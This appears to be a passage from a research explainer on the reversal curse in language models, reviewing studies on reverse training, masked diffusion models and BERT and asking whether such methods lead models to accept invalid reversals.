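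A tester can avoid the problem with the key by writing each option as a full sentence, such as "Aage is a child of Niels Bohr" or "Aage has Niels Bohr as a child", and answering a few questions by hand before running any model. If a model scores far below chance, the tester should rescore the answers with the converse labels exchanged and check that the scoring program could read the answers.

### Whether training against the curse goes too far

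Several methods make models better at valid reversals, but none of the studies below measured whether these methods also make models accept invalid ones.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* checked for side effects on nine standard benchmarks. A model trained on ordinary text plus text with its segments in reverse order averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.5% for a model trained only on the ordinary text and 49.4% for one trained on twice as much ordinary text. Adding reversed text therefore didn't reduce general ability, but these benchmarks don't test whether a model wrongly turns "A is the mother of B" into "B is the mother of A".

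The paper gives a reason to expect little harm. Reversing the words of "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" while keeping the names intact gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise". The backward sentence still describes Cruise as the one who was born, and a model can detect the reversal from the odd syntax. Such text does not teach the model that Pfeiffer was born to Cruise. The argument is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it.

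Masked diffusion models are more concerning. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one order. On reverse questions about facts from T-REx, LLaDA answered 81.5% correctly and Dream 35.0%, while none of the left-to-right models exceeded 3%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' results to a stored link from B to A that doesn't depend on word order.

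That link doesn't depend on what the sentence means. In one of Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer model learned sequences that contained a lowercase letter, its capital and some filler, always with the lowercase letter first. There was no relation word, so the model had no way to judge whether a reversal was valid. With one method of representing word positions, it recovered the lowercase letter 99.8% of the time when the capital came first. By the same mechanism, training on "Socrates is a man" would strengthen a link from "man" to "Socrates", which could make "Socrates" more probable after "a man is". A larger model might learn to use the relation word to block this. Jeon and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't address when such reuse becomes harmful "over-reversal", or whether a model can decide that a reversal is valid.

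In *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2023) trained BERT, which reads text in both directions, to label sentences about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities as true or false. It was about 99% accurate on the reversed order. But they made the false sentences by replacing the right name with one of 30 new names, so the false sentences were all wrong pairings and none was an invalid reversal. The new names also seem to have appeared only in false sentences, in which case BERT could have learned which names belong to true sentences and ignored the descriptions. Wu and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a separate task about sets of names, where BERT tended to reject sentences containing names from outside the sets.

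The abstract facts that Coda-Forno and colleagues used would allow a direct check. After a model has learned "A > B", a researcher could prompt it with "B >" and count how often it wrongly answers "A". The researcher could then compare this rate of false acceptances with how often the model correctly answers "A" to "B <".
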